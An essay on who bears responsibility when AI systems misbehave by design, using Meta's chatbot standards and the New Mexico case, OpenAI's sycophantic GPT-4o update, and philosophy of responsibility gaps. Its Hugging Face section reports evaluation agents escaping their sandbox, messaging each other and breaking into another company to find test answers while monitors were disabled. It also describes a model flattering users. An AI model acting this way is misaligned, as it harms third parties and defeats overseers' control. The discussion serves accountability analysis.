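# Who is responsible when an AI system is designed to misbehave: individuals, office-holders and organizations

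## Behaviour policies, company hierarchies and the kinds of responsibility

Who is responsible when an AI system harms someone is partly a question of moral philosophy and partly one of law. Much of the writing on the subject deals with accidents, in which a system did something its makers neither wanted nor foresaw. Other harms occur when a system follows a rule about its behaviour that people in a company chose to write, approve, or keep after a warning.

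A *behaviour policy* is a decision about how an AI system should act, whether it is expressed in a written document, in the system's training or in its release. *Designed misbehaviour* is harmful conduct by an AI system that people called for, permitted or knowingly risked when they set a behaviour policy. Many people make decisions in these cases. For example, a policy writer drafts a document, a lawyer clears it, an executive wants the product released by spring, and a contractor scores sample answers against the text. Philosophers call the difficulty of holding any one of these people responsible the problem of many hands.

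Meta's rules for its chatbots are an unusually well-documented example. A reporter has published parts of the rulebook, a state has filed staff messages about the product in court, and a judge has ruled against the company, though on grounds not closely related to the rulebook.

### How a company decides what its AI system does

Current chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from a very large number of examples. A company shapes a chatbot's replies indirectly rather than writing them line by line. It does this at several points, and different people make the decisions at each one.

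The most explicit behaviour policy is a written standard that sorts possible outputs into acceptable and unacceptable, usually with worked examples. Policy staff typically draft it, lawyers and public-policy staff review it, and engineers check that they can implement it. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec and Anthropic publishes its constitution, but some other companies keep their standards internal.

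A standard affects a model's behaviour only if someone trains the model on it. Engineers choose a training objective, which is a score that the learning process pushes the model to raise. Part of that score usually comes from people who rate sample answers. These raters are often contractors who follow the company's instructions. If the instructions class an answer as acceptable, the raters approve it, and the model learns from their approval. Raters have almost no say over the instructions, while the engineers who choose the objective have much more influence, because an objective can encourage behaviour that no written policy recommends. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company partly attributed the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down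 clicks, which could encourage flattery even if no company document recommended it.

A system prompt is text that the company places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user, to give the chatbot a persona, a tone and a list of topics to avoid. A product team can rewrite it in an afternoon without retraining the model, so a change may reach the public with far less review than a new standard would get.

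Safeguards around the model include filters that block certain outputs, age checks, parental controls and monitoring. Safety staff propose them, and product leaders decide whether they justify the engineering time and lost usage. Leaving out a safeguard is also a behaviour policy, at least when one person proposed it and another refused. At launch, product executives usually decide who gets the product, when, and with which known faults, and contested decisions go to the chief executive. The board of directors rarely sees rules about wording, but it appoints the chief executive, oversees the company's risks and can demand to know how the product affects children. A contractor who reads transcripts may know more than any director about how the chatbot talks, but has no power to stop its release.

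### The Meta standards case

Meta had a written standard of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", for staff and contractors to use when building and training its chatbots. It covered Meta AI, the company's general assistant, and the other chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described the document on 14 August 2025 in a story reprinted by other outlets, including Global News (*Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). Meta confirmed that the document was genuine.

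One passage in the standards made it acceptable to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". A chatbot could tell a shirtless eight-year-old that every inch of the child was a masterpiece, but it could not describe a child under 13 in terms that indicated sexual desirability. The drafters gave an example of each. The standards also allowed a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and false articles about living public figures if they carried a disclaimer. The drafters added that acceptable outputs were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so the passage on children permitted a kind of behaviour without calling for it.

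According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Horwitz's report does not name the drafters of the passage or say how carefully anyone reviewed it. Approval of a 200-page document is weak evidence that the approver read a given example in it. It is better evidence that the company had a procedure for catching such a passage, and that either the procedure failed or the people running it saw the passage and let it stand.

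Meta removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters sent its questions that August. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, told Horwitz that the passages "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", that other Meta policies prohibited content sexualising children, and that enforcement had been inconsistent. The error is unlikely to have been a drafting slip, because the rule had a worked example on each side of its boundary, so somebody evidently thought about where the line should run. A bad judgment by a few people, which reviewers then missed, fits the evidence reasonably well. Stone also said that Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters had flagged, and the company declined to release the new version. Meta cannot explain those passages as errors, because it kept them after a reporter had pointed them out.

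That September, United States senator Edward Markey (2025) asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in a letter how the company had produced, approved and used the document, and how staff added examples to it. He also asked whether red-teamers, the staff who deliberately attack a system to find its faults, worked from it. Anyone who wants to blame a particular person for the passage needs these answers.

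More evidence became public on 26 January 2026, in a court filing by Raúl Torrez, the attorney general of New Mexico. The filing included internal Meta emails and messages that the state had obtained through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before a trial. DZRH News published Reuters' account as *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors, court filing alleges* (2026). The messages date mostly from early 2024, when Meta released its AI companions, chatbots that play a character and keep the user company.

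In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, objected to a product that would offer adults romantic AI characters under the age of 18, saying it was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block it because it sexualised minors. In February an employee, whose name is redacted in the filing, relayed Zuckerberg's view that companions should not hold "explicit" conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and that adults should not have underage characters for romance. According to the summary of a meeting on 20 February, Zuckerberg asked for rules "less restrictive than proposed", a public argument based on choice and non-censorship, and racier talk about sex for adults. In March two employees wrote to each other that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. One recalled that staff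 had pushed hard for a way to switch the feature off and that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing his decision. They also mentioned work on romance chatbots open to users under 18. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, wrote in an email that he thought the approach was unwise, and asked whether the company wanted its products to be known for sexual interactions with teenagers.

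The state cited these messages to allege that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations. Stone replied that the attorney general was "cherry-picking", and that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit companions be kept from younger users and that adults not create underage companions for romance. DZRH News noted that Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents the state cited. In them, employees report what he had decided, or what a manager said he had decided. These reports may be unreliable, because people in companies do invoke the chief executive's name to end an argument.

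The state and the company may both be describing the same decisions. A ban on explicit talk with younger teenagers would still allow romantic talk that is not explicit, and it would not cover older teenagers. The messages suggest that the policy was looser in those areas. At least in Reuters' account, the messages do not connect Zuckerberg to the passage in the standards. They concern the companion product and its parental controls, while the standards concern acceptable wording. A fair assessment has to treat these as separate decisions, possibly by different people. In January 2026, shortly before the filing became public, Meta withdrew its AI companions from teenagers until it had built a new version.

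### How the New Mexico case ended

Torrez had sued in December 2023, before the companions came out. Gioino (2026) recounts in *Meta’s threat to quit New Mexico* that the case grew from an undercover operation in which state investigators posed as a 13-year-old girl and adults soon flooded the account with solicitations. The New Mexico Department of Justice's briefing, *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), lists claims of deceptive and unfair practices under consumer law and of public nuisance. Both are civil claims, and they targeted the design of Facebook and Instagram. The state won access to Meta's chatbot records only at a hearing on 7 November 2025, three months before trial, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025).

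The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes the trial's two phases. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, $375 million in all. The verdict concerned what Meta had told people. To count violations, jurors had to decide how many under-18s in New Mexico used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away had they known. A verdict in this form does not show whether chatbot evidence influenced any juror.

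Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the public nuisance claim without a jury. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public, such as the right to clean air. On 6 August 2026, the judge held that Meta's platforms had substantially contributed to a public nuisance by harming young people's mental health and exposing them to sexual exploitation. Meta must pay $567 million into a fund for prevention and treatment and follow a long list of orders for five years.

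Four of the judgment's 201 numbered paragraphs deal with chatbots. One records testimony by Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, on how adults and adolescents can misuse Meta's chatbots to create sexualised interactions. In the others, Judge Biedscheid remarks that Meta had argued at length that adolescents get around its safety tools, yet "expressed exasperated surprise" when users did not use the chatbots as intended. The judge concluded that such misuse was foreseeable and to be expected. The resulting order requires Meta, in New Mexico, to prevent romantic or sexualised chatbot interactions with under-18s and to prevent adults from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor.

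Chatbot evidence played a part in the case and led to an order, but the judge mentioned neither the standards document nor the January messages in his judgment. KSL NewsRadio reported the order alongside Reuters' story about the standards, but the judge did not link the two. He based his reasoning on users who misuse a chatbot, whereas the charge against the standards is that the company permitted the chatbot's side of the conversation.

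NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that Damon McCoy, an NYU professor and expert witness for the state, cited internal Meta tests in which the chatbots violated the company's content policies up to 67% of the time. If a chatbot breaks its policy most of the time, the company has enforced the policy badly or launched the product with known faults. Writing a policy that allows too much is a separate failing, and the company could be guilty of either without the other.

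The judge found that Meta "knowingly" designed its platforms to maximise engagement in ways that harm teenagers. The evidence was internal research on features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications, not on chatbots. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that New Mexico's nuisance statute requires knowledge while the older common-law claim does not, and that the judge found both proved. The finding of knowledge is about Meta as a company. Meta Platforms, Inc. was the only defendant at judgment, so the New Mexico First Judicial District Court did not need to say which executive knew what.

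These are a trial court's findings, and Meta has said it will appeal (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). Clay Calvert (2026), in *Lessons from New Mexico*, objects to the whole approach and sees a danger in states using nuisance law to get judges to redesign services that carry speech. Later in August, Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and some territories up to $17.1 billion over claims that its platforms are addictive and dangerous to children, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). A settlement ends a dispute without a court deciding who was right, so this one adds no findings to the record.

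No court has found that the "romantic or sensual" passage harmed a child, or that Zuckerberg overruled the safety staff. Meta admits that the passage existed. The account of Zuckerberg's decisions remains an allegation, supported by some documents.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

People who argue about such a case often talk past one another because the word "responsible" has several senses. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the point in 1968 with a story about a ship's captain. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, since that was his job. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, in the sense that he caused it. A court held him responsible and he faced the legal consequences. And he was morally responsible for the deaths. (Hart had one more sense, the mental capacity to answer for one's actions at all, which the doctors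 said the captain possessed.)

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's list to AI. It examines what could fill each place in the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The paper argues that an AI system can cause an occurrence and have tasks, but cannot bear moral or legal responsibility, because no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose to act otherwise. On this view, only people and institutions can be morally or legally responsible for what Meta's chatbots did.

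**Causal responsibility** means being a cause of the harm, though not necessarily the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest a test that lawyers call NESS, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. Suppose a chatbot sends a 13-year-old a sensual reply of the kind Meta's standards allowed. A sufficient set might contain the rule, training that followed the rule, a product open to teenagers, and the message the child typed. Without the rule, training might have taught the model to refuse, in which case the remaining conditions would not suffice. On this test, the person who drafted the rule, whoever opened the product to teenagers, and the child are all causes, which is a good reason to consider other kinds of responsibility too. The example is hypothetical because neither Horwitz's report nor the New Mexico judgment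 traces an actual conversation back to the rule.

**Role responsibility** covers the duties that come with holding a position. Porter and colleagues divide these into tasks, moral duties and legal duties, and say that the duties an employer assigns should be clear, suited to the context, achievable and free of conflict with the person's other duties. An engineer ordered to meet a deadline that rules out making the product safe has conflicting duties through no fault of their own. At Meta, the obvious case is the chief ethicist, whose job almost certainly included noticing a rule about sensual talk with children. If the chief ethicist approved the standards without reading that part, they failed in this duty, even without any bad intention.

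**Blameworthiness** is being a fitting target of moral blame for something one did or failed to do. Porter and colleagues, following the philosopher Gary Watson, divide moral responsibility into attributability, which means really being the author of an act, and accountability, which means being open to moral sanction for it. When assessing blame, philosophers usually look for control and knowledge. A Meta lawyer who read the passage, understood it, had the power to object and signed anyway would meet both conditions and be a clear candidate for blame. A lawyer who only skimmed the file had the power to object but lacked the knowledge, so any blame would be for failing to read it properly.

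**Liability** is being legally bound to pay, repair or be punished, with or without moral blame. Subject to appeal, Meta is liable in New Mexico for $942 million across the two phases, and no Meta employee owes any of it under the judgment. Because common-law nuisance does not require knowledge, a company could in principle owe a large sum for it even if nobody there did anything shameful.

Someone can be responsible in one of these senses without being responsible in another. Sinha had a role responsibility for child safety and, judging by the January 2024 message, tried to fulfil it, which counts against blaming Sinha for what followed. The company is liable for harms that no employee caused alone.

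### The vocabulary of criminal law

Criminal punishment is the gravest form of liability, and it normally requires more than a harmful result. A prosecutor has to prove a guilty act (*actus reus*), meaning conduct that the law forbids, or a failure to act where the law imposed a duty, together with any result that the crime requires. In most serious crimes the prosecutor must also prove a guilty mind (*mens rea*). It comes in four grades, here from the gravest down:

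- **Intention**: the person acts in order to bring about the forbidden result.
- **Knowledge**: the person is practically certain that the result will follow, whether or not they want it.
- **Recklessness**: the person is aware of a serious and unjustified risk and takes it anyway.
- **Negligence**: the person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person in the same position would have noticed.

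Legal systems word these grades differently and require different grades for a given crime. Which grade fits a choice about a chatbot's behaviour depends on what the people who made the choice foresaw. New Mexico did not have to prove a crime, but its nuisance statute uses one of the grades, "knowingly". That word is harder to apply to Meta Platforms, Inc. than to a drafter or a chief executive, because a company has employees, files and procedures rather than a mind.

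### Three families of answer

Philosophers and lawyers have dealt with this difficulty in three broad ways, and each picks out different people in the Meta case.

*Individual accounts* base responsibility on what a particular person did, knew and could have prevented. On these accounts, the people responsible include whoever drafted the passage on children, the reviewers who read and approved it, and, if the state's reading of the messages is right, Zuckerberg, for refusing parental controls. Someone who objected and was overruled is much less responsible, as is a contractor who never had a say.

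*Role-based accounts* base responsibility on the duties of an office. A chief executive is responsible for what the company releases to children, and a chief ethicist for what an ethics review lets through, even if neither knew of the particular sentence. On this view, an office-holder who says "nobody showed me that page" may be admitting fault, because the job included making sure that someone would.

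*Organizational accounts* hold the company itself answerable. Some treat the acts and knowledge of certain employees as the company's own. In others, the fault can lie in the company's procedures, such as a review process that let through more than 200 pages containing that passage, even if no single reviewer deserves much blame.

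## When a harm counts as designed

Knowing how deliberately anyone caused a harm helps in deciding who should answer for it. "The company designed it that way" can mean that staff wanted people to come to harm, which is probably rare. It can also mean that they allowed something harmful, or that they took a risk that harm would result. Sometimes the claim is wrong, because the system did something that nobody at the company wanted or expected. These differences affect how much blame is fair, and in criminal law they can determine whether anyone committed a crime.

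### Four grades of design

The most deliberate grade is *intended harm*, where harm or deception is the point of the behaviour policy. Volkswagen's emissions software, which behaved differently during official tests, is a well-known case of intended deception. The matching mental state is intention, however sophisticated the machine. Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024) explain in *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law* that someone who commits a crime with a tool is liable whether the tool is a gun or a reprogrammed automated weapon. Even so, the designer's intention may not be the one the crime requires, because a crime of intention concerns a particular result. An engineer who intends to fool a regulator does not thereby intend to damage anyone's lungs, even if the engineer knows that dirtier air will do so.

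*Permitted behaviour* is behaviour that a policy expressly allows but does not call for, like the "sensual" talk with children in Meta's standards. This grade fits the legal categories worst. The drafter intends to permit a reply but may not intend the chatbot to send it, and the chatbot may never do so. The drafter may also wrongly believe that the reply is harmless, and so know about the behaviour but not the harm.

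The more users a system has, the closer its drafter comes to knowing that a permitted behaviour will occur. Suppose each conversation has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a certain permitted reply, and users hold ten million conversations. The expected number of such replies is ten. If the conversations are independent, the chance that none appears is (1 − 0.000001) to the power of ten million, which is less than one in 20,000. The drafter can therefore be practically certain that somebody will receive the reply, without knowing who. It is debatable whether this should count as knowledge in law. A contractor who digs enough tunnels can be practically certain that a worker will die, and prosecutors do not normally say that the contractor knowingly killed that worker. But the contractor is trying to prevent the deaths, whereas a drafter who classes a reply as acceptable has in effect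 told the raters to approve it.

An *accepted risk* is one that people see and take for the sake of something else, such as more usage or an earlier launch. The nearest mental state is recklessness, but only if the risk was serious and unjustified. For example, the designers of a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images can make missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. They know that some healthy people will get frightening results, but they are not reckless, because missing more cancers would be worse.

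Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a lawyers' guide to criminal liability, describes two American prosecutions that depended on what the accused knew about a danger. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, alleging that executives knew of the design flaw and preferred to save money. The jury acquitted the company. In California, Marjorie Knoller's two dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 incidents and repeated warnings to her. The state's supreme court held that she could have the malice needed for second-degree murder if she was aware that her conduct endangered someone's life, even if she did not want anyone dead.

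In the last grade, *undesigned behaviour*, nobody wanted or foresaw what the system did. If somebody should have foreseen it, it is negligence. Otherwise it is an accident, and nobody had a guilty mind. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the backup driver, who was distracted by a streaming device.

Only intended harm, permitted behaviour and accepted risk count as designed misbehaviour. The same chatbot reply may count differently for different people. The person who drafted a rule for the chatbot may have permitted the reply, an executive may have accepted the risk of something like it, and an engineer may never have heard of the rule.

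### Wilful blindness

An executive could try to avoid knowing about a risk by making sure nobody reports it. Lawyers call this *wilful blindness*. Just Security defines it as deliberately avoiding facts that would make one's conduct unlawful, and lists it among the ways prosecutors can establish a defendant's state of mind. The United States Supreme Court set out a fuller test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), where it applied the idea from criminal law to a patent case. The person must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The Court regarded this as worse than recklessness and nearly the same as actual knowledge.

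A product leader is wilfully blind if they strongly suspect that a companion chatbot flirts with 13-year-olds and cancel the test that would measure it because the results might come out in a lawsuit. Recklessness better describes a leader who had the same suspicion but let the test slip because the team was busy, since that leader took no deliberate step to stay ignorant. A leader who never thought of running the test is at most negligent. All three companies' files would show no test, so messages about why it wasn't run are important evidence.

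### Intended and merely foreseen harm

Many philosophers think that intending a harm is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect, a view usually called the doctrine of double effect. In the standard example, one bomber pilot kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. Another destroys a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill the same number of civilians nearby. Defenders of the doctrine hold that the factory raid may be permissible if the military gain is large enough, but that the attack on morale is not.

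A company could likewise want teenagers to become dependent on a chatbot because dependent users come back more often. It would be using the harm as a means to revenue. Another company might want a friendly chatbot and foresee, with regret, that a few users will become dependent on it. According to the doctrine, the first company does something worse even if the same number of teenagers become dependent.

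The main objection is that intentions matter for judging the person but not for deciding whether the act is permissible. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1991 that it would be absurd for a pilot to decide whether to drop the bombs by examining his own intentions. T. M. Scanlon developed the point in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). On this view, people deciding whether to launch a chatbot should ask how many teenagers it would hurt, how badly, and for what benefit, not whether their own motives are pure.

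This objection seems right about the decision to launch, which can't be defended by saying "we only foresaw it". It is weaker against using the distinction to assign blame afterwards, because blame depends partly on a person's attitudes, as Scanlon agrees. A product manager who wanted teenagers hooked deserves more blame than one who was sorry about it.

Outsiders also have to infer what a company's staff intended, and the details of their conduct are often the best evidence. Just Security compares the classified-ads site Backpage with the delivery company FedEx. Backpage staff edited prostitution ads to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderation. Three of its officers were convicted at trial after two others had pleaded guilty. FedEx allegedly kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after official warnings, but it gave them the same service as everyone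 else, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. By the same reasoning, building a feature to deepen teenagers' attachment to a chatbot is better evidence of intent than failing to remove one.

### OpenAI's sycophancy update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training uses several reward signals to score the model's replies on criteria such as correctness, safety, agreement with the company's Model Spec, and whether users like them. For this update, engineers combined a new signal based on users' clicks with several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their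 anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off". They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody specifically flagged sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. The company launched the model because of the good evaluations and user feedback, despite the testers' concerns, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

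The release was complete on Friday 25 April. By Sunday staff knew that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday began restoring the previous version.

Negligence seems to fit this case better than accepted risk. OpenAI wanted users to like the model, but its Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so the harm was not intended and the behaviour was not permitted. For recklessness, the people who approved the launch must have been aware of a serious risk, and "slightly off" is weak evidence of that. The earlier discussions are more damaging, because they suggest that the company knew enough to have built a test. However, this evidence comes from OpenAI's own account, which does not identify who made the decision or what they had read.

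The grade could also have changed within days without any change to the model. If OpenAI had left the update in place after that Sunday because users were clicking thumbs-up, the flattery would have become an accepted risk.

### The intrusion on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. AI agents, models that take actions on computers over many steps, got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) cites an outside investigation that found about 700 agents took part.

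Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to do this, but people there had chosen the conditions. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that it had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had "intentionally not enabled" the safeguards it uses for released products. Testers learn little about how well a model could attack if it refuses to, but this is a weaker reason to leave out monitoring, which need not make a model less capable. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that running the models with ChatGPT's ordinary software and system prompt could reduce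 their tendency to compromise computer systems in this test more than a hundredfold.

In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the security team dealt with a related outage and closed some of the security holes before the evaluations resumed. OpenAI says the leaders of that response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. Training may also have contributed, because some agents had been rewarded after getting around the limits of their environment.

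Nobody designed the intrusion itself, but people chose not to monitor the agents and to carry on after 27 June, when they had some evidence that agents were already breaking the rules. That supports a charge of negligence. It supports recklessness only if the same people realised that agents might attack another company, which neither account establishes. OpenAI's own wording is inconsistent about fault. The technical report, as quoted by Axios, states that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the company's summary, published the same day, uses "should have", which admits fault.

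Slabe observes that a human who did what the agents did would have committed a series of crimes, but that an AI system has no guilty mind. Slabe therefore proposes a new offence for companies.

### The responsibility-gap argument

Cases like this are the reason some philosophers expect AI to cause harms for which nobody can fairly take the blame. In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument its classic form. It runs roughly as follows:

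1. People are responsible for something only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose otherwise.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it operates, and its makers cannot fully inspect what it has learned.
3. Its makers and operators therefore cannot predict or control what it does in a particular situation.
4. So it would be unjust to hold them responsible for what it does.
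5. Society will go on using such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

Matthias concludes that nobody will be responsible for a growing number of harms. In one example, a lift system learns traffic patterns in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which proves costly. The manufacturer could perhaps prove that average waiting times would improve, but could not have predicted that wait.

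Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own, and considers three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong target, and an autonomous system can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. The commanding officer ordered the mission but did not determine the choice of target. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can really punish it. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but not mature enough to bear the blame. Because a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, he concludes that using these weapons would be wrong. Matthias, by contrast, assumes that the machines will stay in use and wants morality and law to adapt.

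In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates responsibility gaps. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the problem reduces to many hands and collective agency, which are much older than AI. Some of the alleged gaps may also be just accidents. Matthias grants that when a remotely operated Mars vehicle falls into a hole in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. Defenders of the gap argument have to explain why a learning machine's accident is any more troubling.

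Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that there is too much responsibility rather than too little. He starts with a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over and kills a child. It would be callous of the driver to shrug and call it bad luck. He owes the parents an explanation and an acknowledgement of his part in the death. Kiener generalises that people are morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. When an autonomous vehicle kills someone, engineers, testers, regulators and users may all meet both conditions. Victims reasonably want people to answer for a harm in this way. But Kiener explicitly distinguishes being answerable from being blameworthy, so someone who believes in a responsibility gap can accept his whole account and still say that nobody is to blame.

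Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the problem instead:

- In a *culpability gap*, nobody is open to blame.
- In a *moral accountability gap*, people cannot explain to one another why they and their systems acted as they did.
- In a *public accountability gap*, citizens cannot get an explanation of decisions by public agencies.
- In an *active responsibility gap*, the people who design or use a system are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm.

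Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that Matthias was concerned with a gap in culpability, and that bureaucracies and corporations can produce the same gap without any AI. Separating culpability from other kinds of responsibility is useful for designed misbehaviour, because a company can close one gap and leave another open. If a written rule permits a harmful reply, someone is probably to blame for it, but the public may have no way of learning who that person is or what their reasons were.

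### When people chose the behaviour

The gap argument is strongest when a machine does something its makers did not choose in any form, and much weaker when applied to a behaviour policy. People who write a rule control it, even if they cannot predict the wording of any reply that follows from it. Sparrow excuses programmers for a machine's choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged, unless they were negligent. A team that classes a kind of reply as acceptable, and then trains a model on raters' approval of such replies, has both predicted and encouraged them.

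Matthias's own examples are compatible with this. In a footnote, Matthias allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. Matthias also excuses the programmer of the lung-cancer program because the programmer shifted its errors towards false alarms, which are less dangerous than missed cancers. That excuse depends on the programmer having made a good choice, not on a lack of control. If the programmer had instead accepted more missed cancers to save the clinic money, the program would be just as unpredictable in any single case, but the excuse would no longer apply.

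Some current AI systems do not rewrite their own rules after release. Engineers trained and tested the updates that changed GPT-4o's personality, and the company decided to release them, so people had a chance to refuse each time.

### How far blame for a policy reaches

Is someone who is to blame for a policy also to blame for every harmful reply the system gives under it? Philosophers discuss a similar question about drunk drivers. At the moment of the crash the driver may be too drunk to control the car, but we trace the blame back to the earlier decision to drink and drive. The driver only needed to foresee the danger of crashing, not that particular crash. Manuel Vargas objected in 2005 that people often cannot foresee, when they make a choice, where it will lead. The objection is weaker for a written policy with worked examples, because the examples record what the drafters had in mind.

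On this approach, a policy's drafters are most fully to blame for a reply that closely resembles something the policy expressly allowed. Their blame is less certain when the system goes further than the policy did, for example if a chatbot that may be romantic becomes sexually explicit. It then depends on whether they should have expected the drift, and people who train these models have reason to expect some. If the policy forbade the reply, any fault lies in the enforcement or the launch, not in the drafting. If the model would have given the same reply without the policy, the drafters are to blame for a bad rule but perhaps not for the reply.

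Luck can determine whether a bad rule causes harm. Suppose drafters at two companies write the same bad rule with the same carelessness. At one company, a filter the drafter didn't know about happens to block every harmful reply, while at the other, a reply reaches a child and hurts her. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman has argued that in such cases the two people are equally blameworthy, but the unlucky one is responsible for more things. If that is right, a drafter whose rule harms a thousand people is not a thousand times more blameworthy than one whose rule harms a single person, but may owe each of the thousand an answer, and the company may have to compensate each of them.

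## The problem of many hands and distributed responsibility

The person who drafted a harmful rule is easy to blame if they understood it, chose it freely and could foresee its effects. In a large company, several people together may meet these conditions when no one of them does. One employee knows what the rule allows, another knows who will use the product, and a third, who knows neither, has the power to delay the launch.

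In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described the problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson thought the two usual responses, blaming whoever was at the top and blaming the whole body, both distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official had helped to cause the outcome, and whether that official had acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

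Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart later gave a stricter definition in their book *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the problem occurs when we can reasonably hold a collective, but no individual, morally responsible for an outcome. They describe a version of the problem for each of five meanings of responsibility, including blameworthiness, accountability and liability. A company that pays compensation may therefore solve the problem for liability but not for blame.

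On the strict definition, the "romantic or sensual" passage in Meta's standards is probably not a case of many hands. Nobody had to combine information from several departments to see what was wrong with it, because a single sentence mentioned both the child and the sensual conversation. Anyone who read the passage and approved it knew enough to be blamed. The public doesn't know who approved it, which is a problem of evidence.

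### How a group can meet conditions that no member meets

Philosophers usually require five things before they blame someone for a harm:

- Capacity: the person can understand moral reasons and act on them.
- Causal contribution: something the person did, or failed to do, helped to bring about the harm.
- Knowledge: the person knew what would probably happen, or should have known.
- Freedom: nobody forced the person, who could have acted differently.
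- Wrongdoing: the person broke a moral duty.

In this constructed example, four people each lack something on this list. A company is about to release a companion chatbot for adults. The rule writer drafts a rule that allows romantic role-play, because the product team says every user will be over 18. The lawyer approves an advertising contract with a video app popular among 13-year-olds, on the understanding that an age check will keep children out, and never sees the rule. The engineer builds the age check and finds that one child in five gets past it, which is better than the company's target. The engineer believes the chatbot only makes small talk. The launch manager can stop the release, but sees only a checklist on which each team has ticked its own box.

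The company releases the chatbot. Ten thousand children try to sign up, and about 2,000 get in and find that it will flirt with them.

| Condition | Rule writer | Lawyer | Engineer | Launch manager | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Causal contribution | Wrote the rule | Approved the adverts | Built the age check | Released the product | Yes |
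| Knowledge | Only that the chatbot may flirt | Only that children will try to join | Only that one child in five gets in | Only that every box has a tick | Every relevant fact, in separate heads |
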